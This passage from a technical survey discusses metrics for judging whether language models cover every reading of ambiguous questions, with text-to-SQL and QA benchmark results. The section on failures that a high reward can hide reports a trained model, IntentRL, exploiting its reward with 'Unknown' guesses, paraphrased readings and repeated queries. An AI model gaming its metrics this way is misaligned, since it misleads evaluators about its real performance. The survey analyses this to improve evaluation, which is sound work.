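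Ordinary word overlap is a poor choice for $f$ because the rewritten questions are nearly identical. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews Jr. have in his career?" and the same question about Clay Matthews III share 10 of their 11 words, so two different readings get an F1 of 0.91.

Min and colleagues therefore created EDIT-F1, which compares only the words each rewrite adds to or removes from the original question. Their example starts with "Who made the play the crucible?"

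| Rewrite | Removed | Added | EDIT-F1 against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "Who wrote the play the crucible?" | made | wrote | |
| "Who made the play the crucible in 2012?" | | in, 2012 | 0 |
| "Who authored the play the crucible?" | made | authored | 0.5 |

The last row is an added illustration. Its rewrite has the same meaning as the reference but shares only one of two edits, so it gets half credit. Min and colleagues acknowledge that EDIT-F1 can miss correct edits that are worded differently. For the question about the founding of New York, their model gave correct dates and reasonable rewrites, but it scored only 0.67 with EDIT-F1.

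EDIT-F1 stops a model from earning credit by copying the original question. In one experiment, Min and colleagues gave models the correct answers and asked them only to rewrite the question to match each one. When $f$ was BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases, repeating the original question unchanged scored 47.4 and their trained model scored 40.1. With EDIT-F1, copying scored 0 and the trained model scored 19.2.

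### Crediting each reading once

The printed formula scores each predicted answer separately, so two answers can earn credit for the same reference. Suppose a question has two reference answers, Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen, and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" is also an accepted name for the first. If a model answers "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", both answers get $c_i = 1$, so precision and recall are both $2/2 = 1$, although the model never mentioned Pippen. If it added a third accepted name for Jordan, its recall would be $3/2$.

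The official scores appear to follow a different rule. Min and colleagues released an evaluation script with the dataset, and their paper includes a scored example that helps to show how repeated answers count. The question asks where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed and has three reference answers. One system answered "Marloes Sands Beach" twice. Three possible scoring rules give different results:

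| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Remove the repeated answer first | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Credit each reference once, but count both answers | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.40 |

The paper reports 0.40, so the scoring evidently credited the beach only once. That example repeats an identical string, whereas the Jordan example uses two different names. An evaluator can test the Jordan case by running the script on its two answers. The F1 should be 0.5 if the script credits each reference once, and 1.0 if it follows the printed formula.

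One-to-one assignment enforces this rule explicitly. The evaluator calculates the similarity $S_{ij}$ between every predicted answer and every reference, then pairs them so that no answer or reference appears in more than one pair. Saparina and Lapata use this method in training, and choose the set of pairs with the highest total similarity:

$$M^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} S_{ij}$$

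Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains every permitted set of pairs. The table shows word-overlap scores for three possible answers to the Silesia question.

| Model's answer | Greater Moravia | The early Polish state | The Holy Roman Empire |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Greater Moravia" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "Moravia" | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| "The Polish state" | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

If we count the best score for each answer, the total is 2.47 and recall is $2.47/3 = 0.82$. One-to-one assignment matches "Greater Moravia" to the first reference and "The Polish state" to the second. This leaves only the Holy Roman Empire for "Moravia", and that pair adds nothing to the total. The total is then 1.80, and recall falls to 0.60.

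Pairing the highest scores first does not always give the highest total. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 against the first reference and 0.7 against the second, while answer B scores 0.7 against the first and 0 against the second. Pairing A with the first reference leaves B with the second, for a total of 0.8. Pairing A with the second and B with the first gives 1.4. The Hungarian algorithm finds the highest total efficiently, but with five answers and five references, a computer could easily try all 120 complete pairings.

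One-to-one assignment works only if the evaluator has separated the answers correctly. If a model writes "Poland, and later the Holy Roman Empire" as one answer, it can receive credit for only one of the two readings it covers.

### How the matcher can change a ranking

Saparina and Lapata scored the same Abg-CoQA outputs by word overlap and with their judge. To measure overlap, they compared predictions with three wordings of each reference answer, kept the highest score, and averaged across the references. The table compares the standard "Instruct" versions of Qwen3 with the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. All figures are percentages for ambiguous questions.

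| Model size and output | Overlap F1: Instruct | Overlap F1: Thinking | Judged recall: Instruct | Judged recall: Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B, readings and answers | 55.2 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 66.2 |
| 235B, answers only | 47.8 | 44.6 | 62.7 | 70.4 |
| 4B, readings and answers | 44.4 | 18.2 | 62.3 | 46.2 |
| 4B, answers only | 48.5 | 31.3 | 58.5 | 60.4 |

Instruct scores higher on overlap in all four comparisons, but Thinking scores higher on judged recall in three of them. Wording probably explains the difference, since Saparina and Lapata note that models not trained on the dataset often phrase their answers differently from its annotators. Some of the reversals depend on small differences. With only 123 ambiguous test questions, the 3.1-point lead in the first row equals full recall on about four more questions. The 7.7-point lead in the second row is stronger evidence.

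The judge could also be wrong, particularly about unusual phrasing. An evaluator who gets opposite rankings from two matchers should have people read a sample of the answers that the two matched differently.

Training can raise a model's score more under one matcher than under another. Saparina and Lapata trained the 4B Instruct model with word overlap as the reward. Its overlap F1 rose by 28.5 points, from 44.4 to 72.9, while its judged recall rose by 15.8, from 62.3 to 78.1. The model covered more answers, but some of the gain in overlap probably came from learning to phrase answers as the annotators had.

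### When an answer stands in for a reading

Most of these methods compare answers, assuming that each answer reveals which reading the model followed. This assumption fails when two readings share an answer. "In what year did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the London premiere or the general release, but both were in 2001. Saparina and Lapata use only distinct reference answers, so their scores cannot show whether a model noticed both readings in such cases.

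A model can also give the right answers without identifying any readings. For the question about whether the suspect was "identified by name", the answer was "yes" for the police and "no" for CNN. A model that replies "yes" and "no" to every such question would get perfect recall and precision.

The Snow White example shows a correct answer attached to a mistaken reading. The system that repeated "Marloes Sands Beach" had rewritten the question about the 2012 film to ask where it was shot in 2017 and where it was shot during the first season of a TV series. The answers alone earned an F1 of 0.40, but the EDIT-F1 score was 0.

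A model can also make the opposite error, giving a wrong answer to a legitimate reading. Saparina and Lapata found that their model sometimes described a valid reading and then answered about a different person. This problem is worse when the model has no text to consult. Without supporting documents, their trained 4B model scored an F1 of only 13.6 on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. They point out that a model could identify every reading and still score poorly because it does not know the facts. An evaluator cannot tell from such a score how many readings the model missed.

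Saparina and Lapata also had people check whether their trained model's answers fit the readings it stated. They sampled 30 ambiguous questions from each of two datasets, which gave 80 reading-answer pairs from Abg-CoQA and 92 from AMBROSIA. Three annotators judged each pair. They found the reading compatible with the answer in 90.0% of judgments for Abg-CoQA and 91.7% for AMBROSIA. All three agreed on 81% of the Abg-CoQA pairs and 84% of the AMBROSIA pairs.

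These figures support using that model's answers as a guide to its stated readings, though about one judgment in ten found a mismatch. They do not measure coverage, because the annotators assessed compatibility even when the answer was wrong and did not compare the readings with a complete list. An evaluator can measure coverage more directly by asking a judge to match the model's stated readings to the reference rewrites, and scoring the answers separately.

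## Recall, precision and full coverage

Matching shows which readings in the reference set a model covered. Several scores can summarise these matches, and they can rank the same models differently.

### The formulas

For one prompt, let $n$ be the number of readings in the reference set, $m$ the number of answers the model gave, and $h$ the number of readings it reached, counting each reading once. Then

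$$\text{recall} = \frac{h}{n}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad \text{F1} = \frac{2h}{m+n}$$

A repeated answer adds to $m$ but not to $h$, so it lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Two further scores are binary. Single coverage is 1 if the model reached at least one reading ($h \geq 1$) and 0 otherwise. Full coverage is 1 if it reached every reading ($h = n$) and 0 otherwise. The evaluator averages each score over all prompts.

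Suppose two models answer two prompts with three readings each, and neither gives a wrong answer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean recall | Mean F1 | Single coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 |

The models have the same recall, but model B has a higher F1 and model A has higher full coverage. Recall is the chance that a user finds their intended reading in the response, if each listed reading is equally likely to be the intended one, so by that standard the models are equally useful. Full coverage matters more to someone who needs every reading, such as a lawyer checking a contract clause for ambiguity.

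When every prompt has exactly two readings, recall on each prompt is 0, 0.5 or 1, and mean recall is the average of single and full coverage. A mean recall of 50% could come from a model that reaches one reading on every prompt, or from one that reaches both readings on half the prompts and neither on the rest.

Full coverage gets harder as the reference set grows. If a model has an independent 80% chance of reaching each reading, it will fully cover 64% of prompts with two readings, 51% of those with three and 11% of those with ten. Full coverage scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets whose reference sets differ in size. One illegitimate entry in a reference set can also make full coverage almost impossible for that prompt.

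### Origins in search evaluation

These scores adapt an idea from the evaluation of search engines. If an evaluator judges each search result separately, ten copies of one relevant page get a perfect score. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* credits Goffman with recognising in 1964 that a document's relevance depends on the documents shown before it. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, applied this to "subtopic retrieval", the task of finding documents that cover many subtopics of a query. Subtopic recall is the share of subtopics that the first $K$ documents cover:

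$$\text{S-recall@}K = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{K} s(d_i)\right|}{n}$$

Here $s(d_i)$ is the set of subtopics in the $i$-th document, and $n$ is the total number of subtopics. If we replace documents with a model's answers and subtopics with readings, we get the recall formula above.

Later "intent-aware" measures weight each meaning of a query by the probability that a user has it in mind. Suppose 90% of people who ask who "did" a song mean the performer and 10% mean the songwriter. Without weights, a response that names only one of them has a recall of 0.5. With weights, a response scores 0.9 if it names only the performer and 0.1 if it names only the songwriter. Weighting would fix AmbigNQ's treatment of all readings as equally important, but an evaluator would need to know how often people mean each one, which none of the datasets described above records.

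Min, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval*, introduced an all-or-nothing measure for searches that return $k$ passages. MRecall@$k$ counts a search as successful if the passages contain all $n$ answers, or at least $k$ of them when $n$ is larger than $k$:

$$h \geq \min(n, k)$$

This cap makes success possible on questions with over 100 answers, but it can also lower a system's score when the system retrieves more passages. For a question with eight answers, five passages that contain five of the answers succeed, but ten passages that contain six fail, because ten passages must contain all eight. On questions with several answers in one dataset, the best system succeeded 56.7% of the time with five passages and 55.1% with ten.

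Full coverage needs a similar cap when the prompt limits how many readings a model may list. Saparina and Lapata allow five, but about 7% of AmbigQA questions have more than that, and one has 41. Without a cap, no model could fully cover those questions.

### Scoring one long response

A chatbot often answers an ambiguous question in a single paragraph, so there are no separate answers to count. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether a reader could use the paragraph to answer each unambiguous version of the question. Its dataset has 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigNQ, for which trained annotators wrote paragraph-long answers.

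Their main coverage score, Disambig-F1, uses a small language model trained for reading comprehension. The model receives the long response and one rewritten question, and picks out a short answer. The evaluator compares it with the reference answer by word overlap, repeats this for every rewrite, and averages the results:

$$\text{Disambig-F1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \phi\left(\hat{y}_{i}^{(k)}, y_{i}^{(k)}\right)$$

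$N$ is the number of ambiguous questions, $n_k$ is the number of rewrites of question $k$, $\hat{y}$ is the short answer that the reading model found, $y$ is the reference answer, and $\phi$ is word-overlap F1.

A simpler score, STR-EM, is the share of reference answers whose exact words appear in the response. If a model answers the question about the founding of New York with "1624 or 1664", its STR-EM is 1.0, although a reader could not tell which date belongs to which event. Disambig-F1 would probably be lower, because the response connects neither date to a rewritten question. Stelmakh and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for a model to score well by mentioning every short answer without context.

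Both scores measure only recall, so longer responses have an advantage. One system returned the best Wikipedia passage it could find, averaging 197 words, and scored 25.8 on Disambig-F1. A language model, T5, condensed the same passage to about 63 words and scored 21.2, yet people who compared answers without knowing their source rated T5's slightly higher overall. To discourage padding, Stelmakh and colleagues multiply Disambig-F1 by ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the annotators' paragraphs, and take the square root.

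The reading model also makes mistakes. Paragraphs by annotators who had the list of readings contained 98.4% of the short answers, but their Disambig-F1 was only 77.4. A score of 60 therefore does not mean a response covers 60% of the readings. The metric still seems to rank systems well. On 45 questions, it had a correlation of 0.99 with people's counts of how many rewrites each response answered.

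Another group of annotators had to find the readings themselves, and their paragraphs contained only 51.8% of the short answers. They had no special training for the task, which may explain part of the gap. But the result suggests that even a careful person would miss many of the listed readings, so a model with a recall of 50% on such a list may do about as well as a person.

### Frontier models on AMBROSIA

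When Saparina and Lapata released AMBROSIA in 2024, Llama 3 70B had the highest recall on ambiguous questions, at nearly 31%, but its full coverage was 1.9%. In *Reasoning about Intent*, Saparina and Lapata tested two newer commercial models on 131 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. The prompt told the models that a question might be ambiguous and allowed up to five readings. They ran GPT-5.4 at three levels of reasoning effort.

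| Model | Recall | Precision | Full coverage | Questions fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 51.8% | 14.5% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 45.6% | 53.2% | 8.4% | 11 |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 49.8% | 49.1% | 14.5% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 50.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% | 21 |

A recall of 50% may sound as if the models handled about half of the ambiguity, but a model could get almost as much without noticing any. The questions have 2.3 readings on average and never more than three, so about 70% have two readings and 30% have three. A model that gave one correct query every time would have a recall of

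$$0.7 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.45$$

A model that writes only one query for an ambiguous prompt can still earn partial recall, but its full coverage would be zero because one query cannot return two different results. Full coverage is therefore better evidence than recall that a model noticed the ambiguity.

Recall also combines different kinds of failure. If we treat every question as having two readings, GPT-5.4's high-effort scores imply a single coverage of about $2 \times 50.3 - 16.0 = 84.6\%$. It therefore reached every reading on roughly 16% of questions, only some on 69% and none on 15%.

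GPT-5.4 fully covered only ten more questions at high reasoning effort than at low effort, and its precision fell by 7.5 points, so a larger share of its queries were wrong or redundant. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini is two questions, which is too small to rank them.

Errors in writing SQL explain only part of the low full coverage. GPT-5.4 answered 82.2% of unambiguous questions correctly. If it had noticed every reading and answered each one independently at that success rate, it would have fully covered about 68% of questions with two readings ($0.822^2$) and 56% of those with three ($0.822^3$), or 64% overall. It fully covered only 16.0%, so it probably failed to list many readings that it could have turned into correct queries.

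Newer models also failed to cover most questions fully. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) gave 90 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, using the original benchmark's prompt. Sonnet 5.5 fully covered 26 questions (29%) and GPT-6 Sol covered 18 (20%). The GPT-5.4 test used a different prompt and selection of questions, so the size of any improvement is uncertain.

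These newer figures may also be slightly too high. Xu and colleagues report that the main query alone covered every reading on 9 questions for Sonnet 5.5 and 8 for GPT-6 Sol, which should be impossible if the readings have different results. The scoring may have allowed extra columns, so that a query returning both the bank and the branch could count for "bank", "branch" and "both".

The procedure can affect coverage as much as the choice of model. When GPT-6 Sol first listed the readings and then answered each one in a separate call, it fully covered 54 of the 90 questions, three times as many as before. Sonnet 5.5 improved only from 26 to 30. But GPT-6 Sol's precision on unambiguous questions fell from 61.4% to 43.7%, because the procedure has no step for deciding whether a question needs more than one answer.

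### Why the test needs unambiguous prompts

A test with only ambiguous prompts would miss much of that downside. The table shows four simple strategies. It assumes that every ambiguous prompt has two readings, that the model always includes the correct answers, and that any further answers are wrong.

| Strategy | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Recall, unambiguous | Precision, unambiguous |
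|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give one answer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always give two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Always give five | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Give two only when the prompt is ambiguous | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model that always lists five readings gains recall just by making more attempts. Its low precision on ambiguous prompts is a partial sign of this, although an evaluator might think the extra answers match legitimate readings missing from the reference list. A model that always gives two answers is harder to detect because it gets perfect scores on ambiguous prompts. Only its results on unambiguous prompts show that it cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

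Evaluators should report scores for ambiguous and unambiguous questions separately. AMBROSIA's test set has 131 ambiguous and 309 unambiguous questions. If we pool them, a model that always gives one correct answer has a recall of 84% and full coverage of 70%, even though it never finds a second reading. Pooling also inflates search scores. With five passages, the best system of Min, Lee and their co-authors succeeded on 64.8% of all AmbigQA development questions, but on only 45.2% of those with several answers.

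Low precision on unambiguous questions can also come from faulty answers to the right reading. When Xu and colleagues kept only the main query, precision on unambiguous AMBROSIA questions was 65.0% for both models, so about a third of questions failed even without any extra answers. Over-listing lowered precision by about 16 more points for Sonnet 5.5, to 49.1%, and by about 4 for GPT-6 Sol, to 61.4%.

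Xu and colleagues designed their own test to separate these errors. Each of its 204 sets contains three requests that differ in only one choice. In one set, the requests are for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose two films each cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. One request specifies the first calculation, another the second, and the third leaves the choice open. Raising the choice when the request already specifies a calculation counts as a false alarm.

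The four models in this test almost never raised false alarms. None gave the alternative calculation when a request had settled the choice, and each described a settled choice as open at most once. They sometimes offered alternatives on other points, but the test did not count these as false alarms.

### Training a model to cover readings

Saparina and Lapata call the model they trained to list readings IntentRL. They started with Qwen3 4B Instruct and asked it to reason about each question before listing readings with their answers. For each training question, the model generates 16 responses. A program compares the answers with the reference set and gives each response a reward:

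$$R = \begin{cases} \text{recall} & \text{if the question has several reference answers} \\ \text{precision} & \text{if it has one} \end{cases}$$

For a question with two readings, a response gets 0.5 for finding one and 1 for finding both. Adding a wrong third answer does not lower the score, because recall counts only the readings found. For an unambiguous question, a correct answer alone gets 1, and a correct answer with one wrong alternative gets 0.5. The training data need reference answers but not written descriptions of the readings.

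The training algorithm then compares each reward with those of the other responses to the same question:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 15 responses cover only one reading and the sixteenth covers both, the sixteenth has an advantage of about 3.9 and the others about −0.26, so a rare success can have a large effect. If all 16 cover only one reading, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

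The starting model fully covered only 3.8% of ambiguous test questions. If every response had that chance of success, about 46% of groups of 16 responses would contain at least one that fully covered the question. Some questions are much easier than others, but this rough calculation illustrates how the model could learn a behaviour it rarely showed at first.

The mix of training questions had a large effect. AMBROSIA's training data contain 1,026 ambiguous and 2,380 unambiguous questions. Saparina and Lapata trained one version of the model on this mix and another on a mix in which they repeated the ambiguous questions until they outnumbered the unambiguous ones three to one. The table compares both versions with the starting model and with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the reference readings and queries directly.

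| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage | Precision, unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.5% | 30.8% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.5% | 75.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL, rebalanced data | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL, original mix | 49.4% | 85.0% | 9.2% | 81.7% |

On the original mix, the model mostly learned to write one correct query. Its recall of 49.4% is close to the 45% expected from that strategy, and almost equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This version would look best if judged only on precision. The same change on Abg-CoQA cut full coverage from 61.0% to 15.5%, while precision on ambiguous questions rose from 53.5% to 81.3%.

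The three-to-one ratio is a choice about how to weigh missed readings against unnecessary ones. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, extra plausible readings are better than silently following a wrong one. In other settings, such as a simple film search, users may prefer a single answer that is usually right.

IntentRL's 74.1% full coverage is far above GPT-5.4's 16.0%, but the comparison is uneven because IntentRL was trained on questions built from the same templates as the test, while GPT-5.4 had only a prompt. Results on AmbiQT, another set of ambiguous database questions, show how much this difference in training matters. Each AmbiQT database has two columns or tables that fit the same word, such as "admission_number" and "roll_number" for a student's ID. Saparina and Lapata tested IntentRL on AmbiQT without further training.

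| Model | Full coverage, AMBROSIA | Full coverage, AmbiQT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct, prompt only | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (4B) | 58.8% | 9.1% |
| IntentRL (4B) | 74.1% | 49.1% |

IntentRL's lead over the much larger untrained model shrinks from 56 points on AMBROSIA to 11 on a new dataset. Some of what it learned evidently carries over, but much of its advantage on AMBROSIA comes from familiarity with that benchmark. The gains from supervised fine-tuning barely carry over.

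Neither result shows how the model would handle more complicated prompts. *ARCS* (2026) criticises AMBROSIA for having at most one point of ambiguity per question and tables of only three to five rows. A prompt with two independent ambiguities, each with two possible meanings, would have four readings.

### Failures that a high reward can hide

IntentRL's reward depends only on the model's answers, so the model can earn a high reward even if its descriptions of the readings are useless. On Abg-CoQA, it sometimes gave "The question is ambiguous" as a reading and "Unknown" as the answer. This occasionally earned credit, because some reference answers in the training data are "Unknown". On ambiguous questions, the model lost nothing by adding "Unknown" as a guess, because recall does not penalise extra answers. On AMBROSIA, some of the model's readings merely paraphrased the question.

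A version of IntentRL that gave answers without stating the readings had the same recall on AMBROSIA, 82.4%, and only slightly lower full coverage, 71.8%. Most of the improvement in coverage therefore does not depend on the model stating the readings.

The model also repeats itself. For the request about horror films and thrillers, four of its five readings had the same meaning and differed only in how the SQL was written. Yin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Ambiguity*, ran IntentRL on all 440 AMBROSIA test questions and found that it always gave five queries, which produced an average of only 2.99 different results.

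This is hard to reconcile with IntentRL's reported precision of 74.7% on unambiguous questions. If a model gives five queries and only one reading is correct, the formula $h/m$ cannot give more than 20%. The published score probably counts every query that returns the correct result, including repeats. Suppose four of five queries return the correct result and the fifth is wrong:

| Way of counting | Precision |
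|---|---|
| Count every correct query | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Remove repeated results first | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Credit the reading once, but count all five queries | 1/5 = 0.20 |

The training reward may have the same weakness. Its general formula credits each reference answer once, but Saparina and Lapata write that for SQL the matching "reduces to exact match". If repeats earned credit during training, the model could keep its precision high by adding several copies of a query it was confident in to one risky guess. An evaluator could avoid this by removing queries with identical results before scoring.

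Yin and colleagues used a stricter measure, perfect match, which a model passes only if it finds every reading and gives no extra results. They compared IntentRL with their own system, AIR, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5. AIR proposes the most likely reading, then searches for a different one, and keeps both only if their queries return different results.

| System | Recall | F1 | Full coverage | Queries per question | Perfect match |
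|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | 85.4% | 78.6% | 82.3% | 5.00 | 20.2% |
| AIR | 81.8% | 72.9% | 75.8% | 1.76 | 49.1% |

These scores are not comparable with the earlier figures, because they pool ambiguous and unambiguous questions and because recall, precision and F1 give partial credit for partly correct results. IntentRL has the highest recall, F1 and full coverage in the table, but AIR has more than twice as many perfect matches. IntentRL fully covered 362 questions, but on 273 of them it also gave unwanted results. The last column is probably the most informative for a user who must choose among the results.

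Perfect match can also be too harsh. AIR failed one question because it interpreted a room that can "accommodate 500 people" as one with a capacity of at least 500, while the reference query required exactly 500. Most people would prefer AIR's reading.

### Missed readings and missing facts

A model can also have low recall because it lacks the relevant facts. In the closed-book AmbigQA test, IntentRL had no documents to consult, and its F1 on ambiguous questions was 13.6. It did little better on unambiguous questions (16.5), which have no second reading to miss, so missing facts probably explain most of the poor result.

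In ASQA, T5's Disambig-F1 depended heavily on the information it was given. T5 scored 7.4 from memory alone, 26.4 with five retrieved passages, and 59.2 with the annotators' supporting material. That material included the rewritten questions and their answers, so the last increase partly reflects T5 being given the readings.

Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had models talk to a simulated user who had one reading of an AmbigQA question in mind. If a model asked about the ambiguity or assumed the wrong reading, the user explained what they meant. Even with this help, final accuracy was 65.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.5% for GPT-5.4. Two smaller models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, reached 34.3% and 30.8%.

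If a model listed every reading but answered each one correctly only 65% of the time, its recall would be about 65%. If its errors were independent, it would fully cover only 42% of questions with two readings. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model had overlooked a third of the readings.

One remedy is to supply the necessary information, as AMBROSIA does with databases and Abg-CoQA does with passages. Another is to ask the model each unambiguous version of a question separately, and measure full coverage only on the questions for which it answers every version correctly. Any reading it then omits is one it could have answered.

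Xu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and the larger Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol this way on 120 ambiguous AMBROSIA questions. Even when a model had answered every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it gave all the readings only 12% to 28% of the time. On the researchers' own sets of three requests, the same measure ranged from 15% for GPT-6 Luna to 58% for Sonnet 5.5. Each model's score covers a different selection of questions, so small differences between models mean little. But the low scores are strong evidence that these models often leave out readings they are able to answer.

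## Diversity scores based on wording, embeddings and entailment

Diversity scores that need no reference set compare responses by their words, by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or by whether one response implies another. Such a score is useful for measuring coverage only if it rates responses that follow different readings as more different than responses that follow the same reading.

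### Counting shared words

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. The score distinct-n pools the n-grams from all the responses and calculates what share of them are different:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

Self-BLEU compares responses in pairs. BLEU is the share of one text's n-grams that also appear in another, combined across several values of $n$ and reduced if the first text is shorter. For $k$ responses,

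$$\text{self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \text{BLEU}(y_i, y_j)$$

A high self-BLEU means that the responses are alike.

Both scores can fail on the request for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget. The two SQL conditions for it express different readings, although they differ only in a pair of brackets. The sentences "Both genres need a 20M budget" and "Horror films and thrillers must each cost twenty million" express the same reading but share no words. In the table, brackets and equals signs count as tokens, and BLEU is calculated from single tokens and pairs of tokens.

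| Two responses | Readings | distinct-1 | distinct-2 | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bracketed query, twice | 1 | 10/26 = 0.38 | 11/24 = 0.46 | 1.00 |
| The queries with and without brackets | 2 | 10/24 = 0.42 | 12/22 = 0.55 | 0.79 |
| The two paraphrases | 1 | 15/15 = 1.00 | 13/13 = 1.00 | 0 |

The second reading barely raises distinct-1, whereas the paraphrases get the highest possible score on every metric. Ranking models by these metrics would favor a model that rewords a single reading over one that gives both.

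The compression ratio is a faster way to detect repetition. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) gives the formula as

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

If ten responses total 5,000 bytes and compress to 2,000, the compression ratio is 2.5. If they compress to 1,000, it is 5, which indicates more repetition. Researchers also use the inverse, so readers need to check which one a paper reports. *SPA* (2026), for example, treats lower values as a sign of more repetition.

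Longer texts repeat more words, which makes them look less diverse on many of these scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports a compression ratio of 2.62 for a set of news articles averaging 452 words, but 2.37 for just their first three sentences. GPT-4's summaries of the articles, at 55 words, had a ratio of 2.36, so the journalists would seem more repetitive than GPT-4 if judged by these figures alone.

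One correction, expectation-adjusted distinct, divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from random draws. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives a formula that, for single tokens, amounts to

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

where $U$ is the number of different tokens, $C$ is the total number and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose $V$ is 1,000. A text with 60 different tokens out of 100 has a distinct-1 of 0.60, and one with 400 out of 1,000 has a distinct-1 of 0.40, but both have an EAD of 0.63.

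Evaluators can also cut all responses to the same length. But a model often mentions a second reading at the end ("If you meant only the thrillers..."), so the cut may remove that reading.

### Measuring distance between embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, and training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The mean cosine distance of $n$ responses is

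$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\right)$$

The Vendi Score starts from the same similarities but estimates an effective number of different responses. The evaluator puts every pairwise similarity into a table $K$, divides it by $n$, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result. These are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and show how the variation is spread across independent directions. *The Vendi Score* (2022) defines the score as the exponential of their entropy:

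$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

It ranges from 1, when all the responses are identical, to $n$, when none has any similarity to another.

Suppose an ideal embedding model gives responses a cosine of 1 if they follow the same reading and 0 if they do not. Ten responses would then score as follows:

| Responses following each reading | Readings covered | Mean cosine distance | Vendi Score |
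|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 and 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| 5 and 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 2.00 |

The mean distance nearly triples from the second row to the third, although the model covers no new reading. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions of the Vendi Score with an order $q$, which controls how much rare responses count. For the 9–1 split, the score is 1.6 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.11 at $q = \infty$. A low order is therefore better for detecting a rare reading, but it is also more sensitive to small differences in wording.

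Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested how 21 embedding scores respond to three properties of a collection: how many categories it contains (variety), how evenly its items are spread among them (balance) and how far apart the categories are (disparity). Coverage concerns only variety, but no score responded strongly to one property without also responding to another. A higher score could therefore mean more readings, a more even split among them or greater distance between them.

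Mean cosine distance also did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi Score. On sets of Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi Score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order of diversity, and the best score, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. However, the sets differed in their mix of topics, and topics are much easier to tell apart than two readings of one question.

### Do embeddings notice a change of scope?

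Embeddings can show that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which addresses the paraphrase error. They are less reliable when a small change in wording alters the meaning, as the brackets do in the film query.

Researchers test embedding models by checking whether they place a sentence closer to a paraphrase than to a version with a changed meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that models often failed when the change was a negation or an antonym. *ALEE* (2026) used similar tests in many languages, and no model was perfect. Models detected explicit negation most reliably and did worse when the subject and object changed places.

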